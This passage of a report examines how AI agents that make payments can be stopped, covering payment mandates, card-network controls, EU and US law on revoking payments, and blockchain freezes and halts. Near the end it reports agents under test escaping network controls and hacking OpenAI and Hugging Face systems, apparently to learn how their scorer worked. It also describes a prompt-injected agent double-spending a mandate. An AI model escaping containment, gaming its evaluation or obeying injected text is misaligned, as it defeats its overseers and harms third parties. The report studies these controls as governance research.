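5. The shop checks its own mandate and charges the token. Signed receipts go back to the agent and the card-holding company.

A customer can also approve repeated payments, subject to a total budget, a minimum time between payments and a maximum number of payments. The mandate can also limit who may receive money, which card or account the agent may use, and the dates on which it may pay. An expiry time is optional in the mandate's format, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest one that lets the agent finish its task. In the trainers example, the mandate lasts one hour.

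The current documentation is inconsistent about currency units. It defines the limit on a single payment in cents, so $200 is 20,000, but one of its examples gives the limit as 100.50. Its example of a total budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. A developer who entered cents where the system expected dollars could set a limit 100 times too high, much as Citigroup's trader typed a dollar amount into a field for the number of units.

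AP2 assumes that developers cannot prevent prompt injection, in which somebody plants text that hijacks a model, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to check mandates. However, it relies mainly on the agent's own software to avoid using one mandate for two purchases at once. Card-holding companies and networks may, but need not, reject the second purchase. If a customer approved one pair of trainers from either of two shops, a hijacked agent could try to buy a pair from each, and both shops would see a valid mandate.

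### Taking the permission back

AP2's documentation has no procedure for revoking a mandate and sets no time limit for a revocation to take effect. It recommends that the shopping agent provide a way to manage active mandates. This is convenient when a customer changes her mind about a purchase, but AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so customers should not have to rely on it alone to revoke a mandate. Deleting the agent's copy of a mandate would not help if the mandate and the agent's signing key were also stored elsewhere.

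The company that issues the tokens would be a better place to check for revocation, since it has to check the payment mandate before the agent can pay. The credential format that AP2 uses has a status field that could direct the company to a list of revoked mandates. AP2 allows developers to use this field but does not require it.

If nobody tells the token issuer about a revocation, the mandate's budget and expiry still limit the loss. The most the agent can spend after the revocation is

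$$L = \min(B - S,\; r \times a \times t)$$

where $B$ is the budget, $S$ is the amount already spent, $r$ is the number of payments per minute, $a$ is their average amount and $t$ is the number of minutes until the mandate expires. Suppose the agent has spent $300 of a $1,000 budget and makes one $50 purchase a minute. With 40 minutes left, it could spend the remaining $700. With two minutes left, it could spend only $100. This assumes that the issuer keeps a correct running total.

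AP2 does not specify what happens to pending payments after a revocation. Token issuers may cancel issued tokens, but the documentation mentions this only as a defence against double spending. A receipt reports either success or an error, so a payment still in progress has no receipt.

An AP2 message format from 2025 had a field that could require the agent to buy only refundable goods. Version 0.2 does not list this limit, although developers can add their own. Restoring it would be useful because refundable purchases are easier to undo, even if nobody stops the agent in time.

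Visa Intelligent Commerce puts more of the control in the card network. Visa issues a token specific to the agent and has the customer authenticate each purchase instruction with a passkey, typically by fingerprint or face. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, Visa then loads the instruction into its network and asks the customer's bank to approve a purchase only if it matches. The bank can then enforce a $500 hotel limit, for example, even if the agent fails to follow it.

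Visa also has a command to cancel an instruction. According to Visa's developer guide, the request must include a verified identity, details of how and when it was verified, and information about the device. This makes it harder for a stranger to cancel someone else's purchases. But in Bank of America's version of the guide, the agent sends the cancellation when the customer decides not to buy. If the agent is malfunctioning, the customer needs a way to cancel without it. Asking the bank to block the card or the agent's token is probably the better emergency stop, because the bank can then refuse every new purchase whatever the agent does.

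### A T-shirt in Spain

In March 2026, Santander and Mastercard announced what they called Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent. The agent bought a T-shirt in Spain (Grant, 2026, *Santander and Mastercard Pilot Agentic Commerce*). It used Mastercard Agent Pay, the counterpart to Visa's scheme. Agent Pay lets an agent pay within limits and permissions that the customer sets in advance.

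Santander (2026) processed the payment on its live systems in a controlled environment, and described it as a pilot, not a commercial rollout. The test showed that an agent's purchase could pass through a bank's normal card systems. Santander did not report revoking the agent's permission partway through or timing a revocation, so the test provided no public evidence about stopping such a purchase. Later that month, Mastercard (2026) announced live agent payments in Latin America and the Caribbean with 17 named banks and other companies, including Santander.

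Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, which the FIDO Alliance describes as a tamper-resistant record of the customer's identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction. Mastercard planned to build it into Agent Pay, though Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* labels the specification a draft, version 0.1. The record would help establish afterwards whether the agent had permission, but it would not return the customer's money.

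### When a payment becomes final

When a buyer pays by card, the seller asks the buyer's bank to approve the purchase, and the bank reserves the money. The seller collects it later, often the same day but sometimes only when the goods ship. Until then, the seller can release the reservation and the buyer pays nothing. Afterwards, the seller can give a refund, or the buyer can dispute the payment through her bank, typically within about 120 days. Card networks accept disputes for reasons such as fraud, duplicate charges and goods that never arrived, but generally not for mistakes by the buyer's agent, such as ordering the wrong size.

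In a batch credit transfer, a company sends its bank a file of payments, and the bank forwards them in groups during the day. In the EU, the money must reach the payee's bank by the end of the next business day. This leaves some time to catch a mistake, although the bank may no longer be obliged to cancel the payment.

A euro instant transfer has to reach the payee within ten seconds of the bank receiving the order, at any hour. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer these transfers to customers who can send ordinary ones. The agent in the report's first example made 20 payments a second, and its owner needed 37 seconds to stop it. If it had used instant transfers, the 540 payments from the first 27 seconds would have reached their payees or failed by the time it stopped. A customer can ask the bank to cap instant transfers per payment or per day, which would work better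 than trying to react within ten seconds.

If a transfer has already arrived, the payer's bank can ask the payee's bank to return it. The payee generally has to agree, so a supplier who received €500 by mistake may return it, but a fraudster will probably have moved the money. When an agent pays on a blockchain, there is usually no bank that can request a return.

### Withdrawing consent in the EU and the United States

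The EU's current payment law, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), treats a payment as authorised only if the payer has consented to it. Under Article 64, a payer can withdraw consent until the payment order becomes irrevocable. They can also withdraw consent to a whole series of payments, after which any further payment in the series counts as unauthorised. Revoking an agent's standing mandate would have this effect, provided the bank knows about it.

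Article 80 sets the moment at which an order becomes irrevocable:

- A payer cannot revoke an ordinary transfer once her bank has received the order.
- For a transfer with a future date, she has until the end of the business day before that date.
- For a payment made through the seller, such as a card payment, she loses the right once she has given the seller her consent.

After these deadlines, the payer can revoke a payment only if her bank agrees and, for card payments, the seller agrees too. An ordinary transfer can therefore be irrevocable while the money is still at the payer's bank.

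PSD2 also contains something close to a legal stop button. A bank must always provide a way to report the unauthorised use of a card or other payment instrument, and must prevent all further use after the report. The customer does not bear losses from payments made with the instrument after the report, unless she has acted fraudulently. This gives the bank a good reason to act quickly, even though PSD2 does not set a deadline in seconds. It is less clear that these rules cover a customer who has changed her mind about an agent that has stayed within its mandate.

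Companies have weaker protection than consumers because PSD2 lets a bank and a business customer agree that the rules on withdrawing consent, irrevocability and liability will not apply. A company that gives an agent access to its account should therefore check its contract with the bank before relying on these rules.

The EU plans to replace much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation. Lawmakers reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025, and HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) still described it as provisional in July 2026. The European Commission's 2023 proposal left the rules on consent and irrevocability largely unchanged and mainly changed those on fraud and refunds. One change would let consumers reclaim, within eight weeks, payments that a seller collects under a standing permission. That would help someone whose agent had signed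 up for an unwanted subscription, but probably not someone whose agent had placed a single order. The final text may differ from the proposal.

American law gives the sender of a wire transfer more time to cancel than PSD2 does. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted, the sender can cancel until the bank accepts the order, which the sender's bank does by carrying it out. The bank must also have a reasonable opportunity to act on the cancellation. Suppose a company sends an order at 10:00 and cancels it at 10:05, before the bank is due to carry it out at 10:20. The cancellation probably works under Article 4A, but under PSD2's default rule the order became irrevocable at 10:00, unless the bank agrees to cancel it. The difference hardly matters if the bank carries out wires within seconds.

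Once the sender's bank has carried out the order, the sender can cancel it only if the bank agrees or a rule of the transfer system allows it. The bank must also get the order it passed on cancelled. If the payee's bank has accepted the payment too, Article 4A restricts cancellation to unauthorised payments and certain mistakes (duplicates, overpayments and payments to someone who was not entitled to the money). This would cover an agent paying an invoice twice, but probably not an agent buying the wrong software.

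### Two hundred invoices

Suppose a company's agent has sent payments for 200 invoices of €500 each, €100,000 in total. At 10:00 on Wednesday, a manager notices that some are wrong and revokes the agent's mandate. The table assumes that PSD2's default rules apply and that the company's bank has received every transfer order.

| Payment at 10:00 on Wednesday | Number | Amount | What the company can still do | Whose consent it needs |
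|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment approved but not collected | 25 | €12,500 | Ask for the reservation to be released | The seller's |
| Card payment already collected | 15 | €7,500 | Ask for a refund, or dispute the payment if it has grounds | The seller's for a refund; card rules decide a dispute |
| Batch transfer dated Friday | 40 | €20,000 | Cancel it by the end of Thursday | Nobody's |
| Batch transfer due to leave today | 60 | €30,000 | Ask the bank to remove it from the batch | The bank's, or the supplier's once the money arrives |
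| Instant transfer completed | 58 | €29,000 | Ask for the money back | The supplier's |
| Instant transfer sent seconds ago | 2 | €1,000 | Find out whether it arrived | The supplier's if it did |

Revoking the mandate prevents the agent from paying a 201st invoice if the revocation reaches every service that accepts the agent's instructions. It does not by itself cancel any of the first 200 payments, including the Friday transfers that the bank already holds.

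The company can cancel only €20,000 without anyone's agreement. The next priority is the €30,000 in today's batch, which the bank may be willing to remove if it has not yet sent the file. The 58 completed instant transfers are final, and so are the 15 collected card payments unless the company can dispute them. The other 25 card payments can still be released, but not by the company itself.

If the agent had sent those 60 batch payments as US wire transfers, the company could have cancelled any that its bank had not yet carried out, as long as the bank had a reasonable opportunity to act on the cancellation. That would have raised the amount the company could cancel without anyone's agreement from €20,000 to as much as €50,000.

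The company would do better to check Friday's 40 invoices before deciding which payments to cancel, because most may be genuine. If all 40 are genuine and due that day, cancelling every payment would entitle each supplier to at least €40 under EU late-payment rules, or €1,600 in total, plus interest. If four are wrong, letting all 40 payments go out would put €2,000 at risk. At five minutes per invoice, one person could check them all in three hours and 20 minutes, well before Thursday's deadline.

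### A safe state for payments

The example suggests three conditions for a safe state. Meeting them prevents the situation from getting worse, but does not require the company to get its money back, which could take months.

First, the agent must have no authority left to pay. The company has to revoke the mandate with the agent's provider, the card issuer and the bank, and cancel any tokens that still work. Someone other than the agent must keep enough access to send cancellations. Each service should confirm that it now refuses the agent's instructions. A small test payment that should fail would be better evidence of this than a message on the agent's own dashboard.

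Every payment already sent must also be accounted for. At any moment,

$$N_{\text{sent}} = N_{\text{completed}} + N_{\text{cancelled}} + N_{\text{rejected}} + N_{\text{pending}} + N_{\text{unknown}}$$

The company is not in a safe state until $N_{\text{unknown}}$, the number of payments whose status is unknown, is zero. At 10:00, 73 payments are complete, 125 are pending and two are unknown. Those two are the latest instant transfers, and the bank has to report within seconds whether they arrived. If a payment never gets a receipt, its status stays unknown until somebody asks the bank, and sending it again could pay the supplier twice.

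Pending payments are acceptable if each has a deadline and a person responsible for it. Someone should contact the bank immediately about today's 60 transfers, but the 40 scheduled for Friday can wait for the invoice check.

Finally, when the agent is stopped, a named person should be able to make the payments that cannot wait, such as electricity and insurance bills. The company should choose this person and test her access beforehand, because she may need a bank login that takes days to arrange.

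The company also can't stay in this state for long. By the end of the month it will have another 200 invoices, and it will need either a repaired agent or enough staff to pay them. A household customer whose agent was only waiting for the price of trainers to fall can leave it off indefinitely.

### The payment network as the stop point

A card network or bank can refuse an agent's payments without access to its model or its owner's computers. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton develops this into a broader proposal for governing AI. He works in payments operations at the Bank of England and wrote the post in 2025 for its staff blog, where authors give their own views, not the Bank's.

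Denton compares payments with the advanced chips used to train AI models, which governments can monitor because few companies make them. Payments also pass through few institutions, which already measure and block them to enforce sanctions and money-laundering rules. Many AI systems run across several cloud services and countries, so there is no single machine to unplug. If agents depend on payment institutions, withdrawing the agents' access could serve as a "de facto 'kill switch'".

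He suggests registering wallets that agents control, limiting the number, value or purpose of their payments, flagging unusual activity, and preparing to cut off agents in high-risk situations. Agents would have narrower permissions than people, who would keep their existing freedom to pay. Regulators could relax these limits later if fears about agents proved exaggerated, which is an advantage over measures that are hard to reverse.

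The proposal works only if the card network can identify payments made by an agent. Visa's agent-specific tokens should make this possible even when the agent fills in a shop's ordinary checkout form. But if a customer gives an agent her normal card number, its purchases may look like hers, and the network could then block them only by blocking her card. An agent that also has access to her bank account could keep paying from it after the network had blocked its card payments.

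A network also has little information about whether a purchase is sensible. Denton recounts how an OpenAI agent called Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a journalist without asking him to confirm. A $25 cap would have blocked the purchase, but a $50 cap would have allowed it, and a $31 grocery order does not look suspicious. The journalist needed a network or bank that refused any payment he had not confirmed.

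Denton acknowledges that agents could use cryptocurrency to avoid banks, but argues that they would still need to exchange it for ordinary money to do much in today's economy. He goes too far in claiming that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale, because an agent inside a company's systems could delete the company's records without spending anything.

Cutting off every agent at once would also block rent and supplier payments by agents that were working properly. A network-wide stop would be easier to justify if it let essential payments continue up to a small limit. Denton suggests that central banks, consumer regulators or a new authority could share responsibility for deciding when to use it, but does not say which of them could order a stop or who could lift it.

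British law already lets a payment firm delay certain transfers for up to 72 hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster has tricked the payer and the firm needs time to contact the payer, as HM Treasury explains. An agent's mistake alone would not qualify, because it is not fraud. Extending the power to suspected agent errors would give customers time to respond, but would also delay some legitimate payments.

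### Who pays when an agent exceeds its mandate?

Suppose a customer tells her agent to spend no more than €200 on a hotel and it spends €900. If the payment counts as unauthorised, her bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. If it counts as authorised, the bank owes her nothing under that rule, and she has to try to recover the money from the hotel or the agent's provider.

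The result may depend on where the cardholder set the limit. If it was in a signed mandate that the card network or bank was supposed to check, the record would show that the payment exceeded her consent. If she only typed it into a chat with the agent, the bank might have seen only a valid card and a successful security check. The bank could then argue that she had authorised the agent to use her card and that the agent's mistake was between her and its provider.

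PSD2 puts the burden of proof on the bank when a consumer denies authorising a payment, and a record that her card was used does not necessarily prove that she authorised it. But those rules were written with thieves and faulty systems in mind, not a program to which she had deliberately given her card. The bank might also claim that a customer who broke its terms by sharing her login with an agent was grossly negligent.

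Britain's version of these rules raises the same problem. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says the main question is when an agent's payment exceeds the payer's authority, whether because the model invented something or because it pursued its goal too far. He expects the answer to depend on how the rules on consent, following the card issuer's terms and liability for unauthorised payments interact.

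An agent can also make a bad purchase without exceeding its mandate. If a customer allowed €200 for a coat and the agent bought one she dislikes for €180, she still authorised the payment. EU consumers can usually return goods bought online, such as the coat, within 14 days. This right does not cover hotel bookings for specific dates or purchases made by businesses.

American companies that send wires carry more of the risk. Under Article 4A, a bank can generally hold a business to an order that passed a commercially reasonable security check, if the bank acted in good faith and followed the agreed procedure. An agent that uses its owner's real credentials would pass the check. So if the company has revoked the agent's authority internally but has not told the bank, the company will probably bear the loss.

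Payment Expert (2026) reported in March that the UK's FCA would look at whether agent payments need new regulation, and HM Treasury opened its consultation on 14 July. HM Treasury acknowledges that the existing payment rules predate AI and may not fully support agents. It asks whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating, but does not propose who should bear the loss.

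The consultation was due to close on 6 October, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments* (2026). The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* expected the Treasury to respond in the last quarter of 2026. In *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce*, GoCardless expects the reforms to create a "trust framework" covering legal liability, and argues that customers must be able to switch off or override an agent as soon as they want to. GoCardless sells payment services for agents, so it benefits if customers trust agents.

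Until the law is clearer, contracts will settle much of this. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* recommends that contracts specify who sets and checks the mandate, when the agent must stop, who keeps the records and how the parties share losses. For the hotel booking, a contract could make the agent's provider pay for anything above €200 and the bank pay for anything it approved after receiving a revocation. In April 2026, American Express introduced protection for purchases made by agents, which The Payments Association describes as the first from a card scheme.

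## Blockchain agents: transfers that cannot be recalled and halts that cause losses

A blockchain is a record of who owns what, kept in identical copies on many separate computers. Each account has a private key, a secret number, and anyone who signs a transfer with that key can move the account's money. An agent that holds the key can therefore pay without a bank. The computers check the signature and the balance, but not whether a person or a program decided to make the transfer. Once they have confirmed it, the owner has no bank or card issuer to ask for a refund and normally depends on the recipient to return the money.

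In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) argue that harm from blockchain agents, whether by mistake or through misuse, is unusually hard to undo because nobody can freeze accounts or reverse transactions. That reason is overstated, as they partly concede, because some issuers of digital dollars can freeze them and Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has been through at least one rollback. But it is close to true for someone whose agent has just paid the wrong address. Marino and Juels conclude that safeguards often have to be in place before the agent gets access to the money.

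An owner also can't cancel a signing key the way a bank cancels a card. The key to an ordinary blockchain account is permanent, and a copy works as well as the original. If the owner thinks a faulty agent may misuse the key, she has to move all the assets to a new account before the agent spends them.

### An agent that gave away its tokens

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens worth about $450,000 by mistake. Its operator, Nik Pash, had given it $50,000 in cryptocurrency, a social media account and permission to trade. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent had regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the tokens and sent them to people who begged for money online.

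In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash explained what went wrong. The agent's session crashed over a malformed tool request, and he had to start a new one. The agent reread its old conversations and resumed its earlier behavior, but it no longer had any record of the tokens it already owned. When somebody asked for about $320, it bought roughly $300 of tokens and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook the entire balance of 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

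The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, gives $441,000. Both figures probably overstate what Pash could have sold the tokens for, because selling 5% of the supply at once would have pushed the price down. The explanation of the error is also Pash's own.

As with the agent that pays its invoices twice, the loss occurred because the agent was restarted without comparing its records with the account. A cap of $500 per transfer would have prevented the loss, but only if it covered every asset in the wallet, including tokens that strangers added after Pash's deposit. Pash might reasonably have thought that $50,000 was the most he could lose and capped only the currency he had deposited. The simplest fix would be a list of assets the agent may send, with everything else blocked until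 the owner adds it.

### Several steps in one transaction

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to its rules. One transaction can use several contracts in a row. An agent might borrow $1 million from one contract, buy a token through a second, deposit the token in a third and borrow against it there. The blockchain carries out either all of these steps or none of them. The agent therefore can't be left with a half-finished hedge, but nobody can intervene between the steps.

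Anyone who wants to stop such a transaction has to do so before the blockchain confirms it. *DeFiFusion* (2026), which presents a system for detecting price manipulation, claims that administrators would have time to pause the contracts under attack, because the system classifies a transaction in seconds and confirmation takes seconds to minutes. This looks optimistic. The system works from event logs, which a transaction produces only when it runs, so somebody would have to simulate the transaction first. The pause is also a transaction and would have to get onto the blockchain before the attack, but an attacker can often pay a higher fee to go first.

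Checking transactions before they run avoids that race. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, describe the Credible Layer, which lets developers write rules about what must never happen, such as a healthy loan becoming eligible for a forced sale within a single transaction. The network's sequencer, the computer that puts transactions in order, tries out each one and drops any that would break a rule. Linea, a network built on Ethereum, added this check to its sequencer in January 2026. Elem and Talmon credit the design with zero false positives, but that holds only if the developers wrote the rule correctly.

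### Who controls each stop

An agent's owner controls only the first of the four stops below.

| Stop | Who controls it | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit or expiring key | The agent's owner | Transfers above the limit or after the expiry | Completed transfers and open loans |
| Pause function in a contract | Key holders, a committee or voters, depending on the contract | Some or all uses of that contract | Money inside the contract that users may be unable to withdraw |
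| Issuer freeze | The company that issues the coin | Transfers of that coin from a blocked address | Other assets at the same address |
| Action by the whole chain | The validators, whose computers confirm transactions | Transactions from certain addresses, or all transactions | Money that has already moved to another blockchain |

The owner can limit the agent's spending by keeping the money in a smart contract that checks every instruction. She keeps the main key and gives the agent a session key that might allow $200 per transfer and $1,000 in total, to three named recipients, until six o'clock. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends putting such limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the software directing the agent misbehaves. The owner can also revoke the session key early, but revocation is itself a transaction and may be delayed when the network is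 busy, whereas an expiry time needs no further action.

She could also divide the signing power. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes services in which the agent holds one share of a key and cannot sign without the others. This helps only if the holders of the other shares check the transaction. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for agents in commerce, warns that requiring several signatures may be too slow for high-frequency trading.

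Many contracts have a pause function. A few key holders can trigger it quickly, whereas a public vote is slower but harder to abuse. Elem and Talmon compared 705 thefts and similar incidents and found that containment time varied with who had the authority to act. Narrow interventions, such as blocking one account or one feature, contained losses at least as often as broad ones and were slightly faster at the median. This doesn't prove that narrow interventions work better, since developers may choose them when they already understand the problem.

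The agent's owner may have no say in the pause. Thieves stole $5.9 million from Wasabi, a trading application that more than 50 AI agents used for leveraged positions. Virtuals, the platform that had connected those agents to Wasabi, then froze their margin deposits (the money that backs such positions), according to Rekt's *Wasabi Protocol*. The freeze was a sensible precaution, but an agent that cannot add or withdraw margin may be unable to respond when prices move.

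The issuers of USDC and Tether, which are stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar), can freeze an address so that it cannot send their coins. Marino and Juels suggest that issuers could also ask for evidence of human approval when a transfer looks abnormal. A recipient can escape a freeze by exchanging the coins for something else first. An issuer would also presumably want more than an owner's word that her agent had made a mistake before freezing the coins.

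Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains that found active functions for freezing funds on 16 of them. Another 19 could add such functions with fairly small changes. Validators can also halt a whole chain, as BNB Chain's did during a $570 million theft in October 2022. During a halt, nobody can use the chain to repay a loan, even if the repayment is urgent.

### MakerDAO, 12 March 2020

MakerDAO is a lending system built from smart contracts on Ethereum. In 2020 a user could lock up ether, Ethereum's currency, to borrow a stablecoin called Dai. If the ether lost too much value, the contracts auctioned it to repay the loan. The bidders, known as keepers, used automated programs.

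Suppose $150 of ether secured a loan of 100 Dai. Keepers would normally bid against each other until one paid the 100 Dai for perhaps $105 of ether, and the borrower would get the rest back, minus a penalty.

On 12 and 13 March 2020, ether lost more than half its value in 36 hours, and a rush of transactions slowed Ethereum and sent its fees soaring. Four keepers, the bidders in MakerDAO's auctions, were active, according to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020). Congestion prevented one keeper's program from bidding for several hours, and another keeper ran out of Dai. The other two won many auctions with bids of almost nothing because nobody outbid them. CryptoNewz (2020) reports that MakerDAO's voters had earlier cut the minimum bid duration from three days to ten minutes, which left little time for a rival to come back.

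MakerDAO counted 4,447 auctions involving about 1,200 loans and reported a shortfall of roughly 5.4 million Dai. The often-quoted loss of $8.3 million comes from the research company Whiterabbit, which, according to ForkLog, found 1,462 auctions won with zero bids and put the losses at $8.325 million. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* puts the ether that bidders took at over $8 million. These dollar figures are compatible with MakerDAO's shortfall because they measure the value of the ether that bidders got for nothing, while the shortfall is the debt that the auctions failed to repay.

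MakerDAO covered the shortfall by creating and selling new voting tokens, which diluted the existing ones. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reports that in September 2020 MakerDAO decided not to compensate the borrowers whose ether had been sold for nothing.

Doing nothing was dangerous here because the auctions continued without the missing bidders. A keeper that stops bidding takes on no new risk itself, like the firms that paused their trading systems in the 2010 flash crash. But the contracts relied on competition between keepers and sold the ether to the highest bidder even if that bid was close to zero. The same thing could happen again if AI agents did the keepers' job and their owners all switched them off in a falling market.

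MakerDAO's voters later gained the ability to suspend auctions immediately, according to Crowdfund Insider. But if the $150 of ether in the example fell to $90 during a suspension, even a perfectly competitive auction could no longer repay the 100 Dai. A minimum price would address the fault more directly, because the contract could refuse any bid below half the market value. The contract would need an up-to-date market price, however, and MakerDAO's price updates were late that day.

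### Stopping an agent that has an open loan

A borrower's agent is also risky to stop. Suppose it has locked up ether worth $C$ to borrow an amount $D$, and the contract sells the ether once it is worth less than 1.5 times the loan. The loan survives a fall in the price by a fraction $f$ only if

$$C(1-f) \ge 1.5D$$

With $100,000 of ether backing a $60,000 loan, any fall of more than 10% in the price of ether triggers a sale. A working agent would add ether or repay part of the loan as the price dropped. If the owner revokes the agent's key and does nothing else, the contract still sells the ether when the price reaches the limit.

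Before leaving the loan unattended through a possible 60% fall, the owner would have to repay about $33,300 of it. Repaying all of it would remove the risk, but the agent may have tied up the borrowed money in another trade. The order of the steps matters, as it does in a chemical plant. She should first block new borrowing and transfers, then deal with the loan, and only then remove any remaining access.

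A restricted session key would help with the middle step. It could let a simple program repay the loan or add ether as collateral, and do nothing else. If the program malfunctioned, it could not send money to a stranger, and at worst it would lock up more ether than necessary, which the owner could withdraw later.

### The Cetus theft and the power to freeze

On 22 May 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on the Sui blockchain. A flaw in the exchange's calculations let the thief put in nearly worthless tokens and withdraw valuable ones. Cetus suspended its contracts, which prevented further losses but did not recover the stolen money. The thief moved part of it to Ethereum, and Sui's validators froze the remaining $162 million.

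Sui's validators froze most of the stolen funds by refusing to process the thief's transactions. Digital Money Box's *Sui validators freeze majority of stolen funds in $220M Cetus hack* (2025) quotes a Sui Foundation statement that many validators were "ignoring transactions" from the addresses holding the funds. Validators put up currency, called stake, and a transaction on Sui needs approval from those with more than two-thirds of it. Validators with a third of the stake can therefore block a transaction by not approving it.

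Returning the money required a much greater power, because somebody had to move it without the thief's signature. Sui announced on 29 May that validators holding 90.9% of the stake had voted in favour of doing this, in a post quoted in iTiger's *Sui community approves on-chain vote to recover funds* (2025). The money was to be held in trust in a wallet that needs several signatures until it was returned to users.

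TheBitTimes' *Cetus And Sui Face Centralization Backlash* (2025) quotes critics who called the freeze censorship and said it undermined decentralisation. They object that a chain able to freeze a thief's money has a central authority, even if it is called decentralised. A government could press the same validators to freeze a dissident's savings. Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* compares the Sui vote with the 2016 Ethereum vote that restored stolen funds and split the Ethereum community.

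Elem and Talmon reply that this is a trade-off designers should weigh openly. They accept that the power to intervene has a downside even if nobody uses it, since users may trust the chain less and somebody could abuse the power. They weigh this against about $10 billion of losses from technical exploits between 2016 and 2026 that emergency powers might have reduced. How much trust a chain loses depends on how narrow the power is and who holds it. On Sui, the freeze applied to the thief's addresses, and everyone else could keep trading.

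The reply is reasonable but does not fully answer the critics. The validators froze the money a week before voting, and the vote was weighted by stake, so users without stake had no say. Elem and Talmon themselves warn that emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. The improvised response worked this time, but a published procedure with a time limit on each freeze would be easier to defend.

None of this is much help to someone whose agent has made a mistake. The Cetus thief plainly had no right to the money, whereas a mistaken agent signs a valid transfer to someone who may have done nothing wrong. Sui's validators seem very unlikely to organise a vote over a loss like Pash's $450,000.

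### Limits before the transfer and compensation after it

Dubai's Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority (VARA), which licenses cryptocurrency firms, wants agents to have both limits and a stop mechanism. iProUP's *Los agentes de IA ya mueven plata en bancos y cripto* (2026) reports VARA director Paul Boots's view that, because nobody can reverse a confirmed transfer, firms should enforce an agent's permissions at the point where transactions are carried out, beyond the agent's reach. A cap of $25,000 per transfer would not be enough, because an agent could make dozens of transfers in a row, and 40 would total $1 million.

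VARA also wants limits on a firm's whole portfolio, because two agents can each do their job correctly, one seeking high returns and the other looking after cash, and together leave the firm without enough collateral to meet an unexpected demand.

Another VARA official, Sean McHugh, said in September 2026 that AI dealing with customers or markets needs a functioning "kill switch", according to Khaleej Times' *Firms cannot outsource accountability, even to AI, says Dubai regulator* (2026). However, both positions come from officials' remarks in the press, and McHugh describes VARA's rulebook as based on principles rather than detailed prescriptions.

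*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compensate users when a harmful transfer cannot be reversed. An agent's provider deposits money in a smart contract and promises, for example, that the agent will never pay anyone outside an approved list. The provider's software logs each action and regularly records a digital fingerprint of the log on the blockchain, so that nobody can alter the log unnoticed. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim with a deposit, and an independent verifier checks the log. If the verifier confirms the claim, the contract pays the user a fixed amount. If the provider fails to produce the log within three days, the user wins automatically.

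On three sets of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when the agents recorded permissions and other relevant information in a structured form, although the system also wrongly reported violations in about 7% of runs without any. The provider sets the payout in advance, so a large mistake could cost the user far more than the payout covers. Pash would have gained nothing from the scheme, since he ran the agent himself and would have been claiming against his own deposit.

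## General-purpose agents: who stopped them, and where a halt can be applied

A spending limit or a kill switch for orders controls only one kind of action. A general-purpose agent may read mail, run software, search the web and pay a bill in one task, so blocking its payments does not stop its other actions. It also depends on machines owned by several companies, and whoever notices a problem may not control any of them.

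### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company did not yet know whose agents they were.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were OpenAI models whose hacking skills the company was testing with reduced safeguards. They got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Perez, drawing on an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that 700 of the about 1,200 agents under test joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the program that scored their test worked.

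OpenAI had more than two months to notice the behaviour behind the break-in, which first appeared in its research environment in May, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. The 97 e-mails that nobody at Knight Capital read are a similar case. The public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of those earlier weeks, because OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

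Hugging Face spotted the intrusion by correlating several signals, IT Brief Australia reports. It then ran its own AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to work out which credentials the intruders had touched and which activity was a decoy. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety rules blocked some of the analysis, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company switched to GLM, a model that anyone can download and run. A bank that plans to use AI to sort wrong payments from right ones after a stop should check beforehand that its chosen model will perform that analysis.

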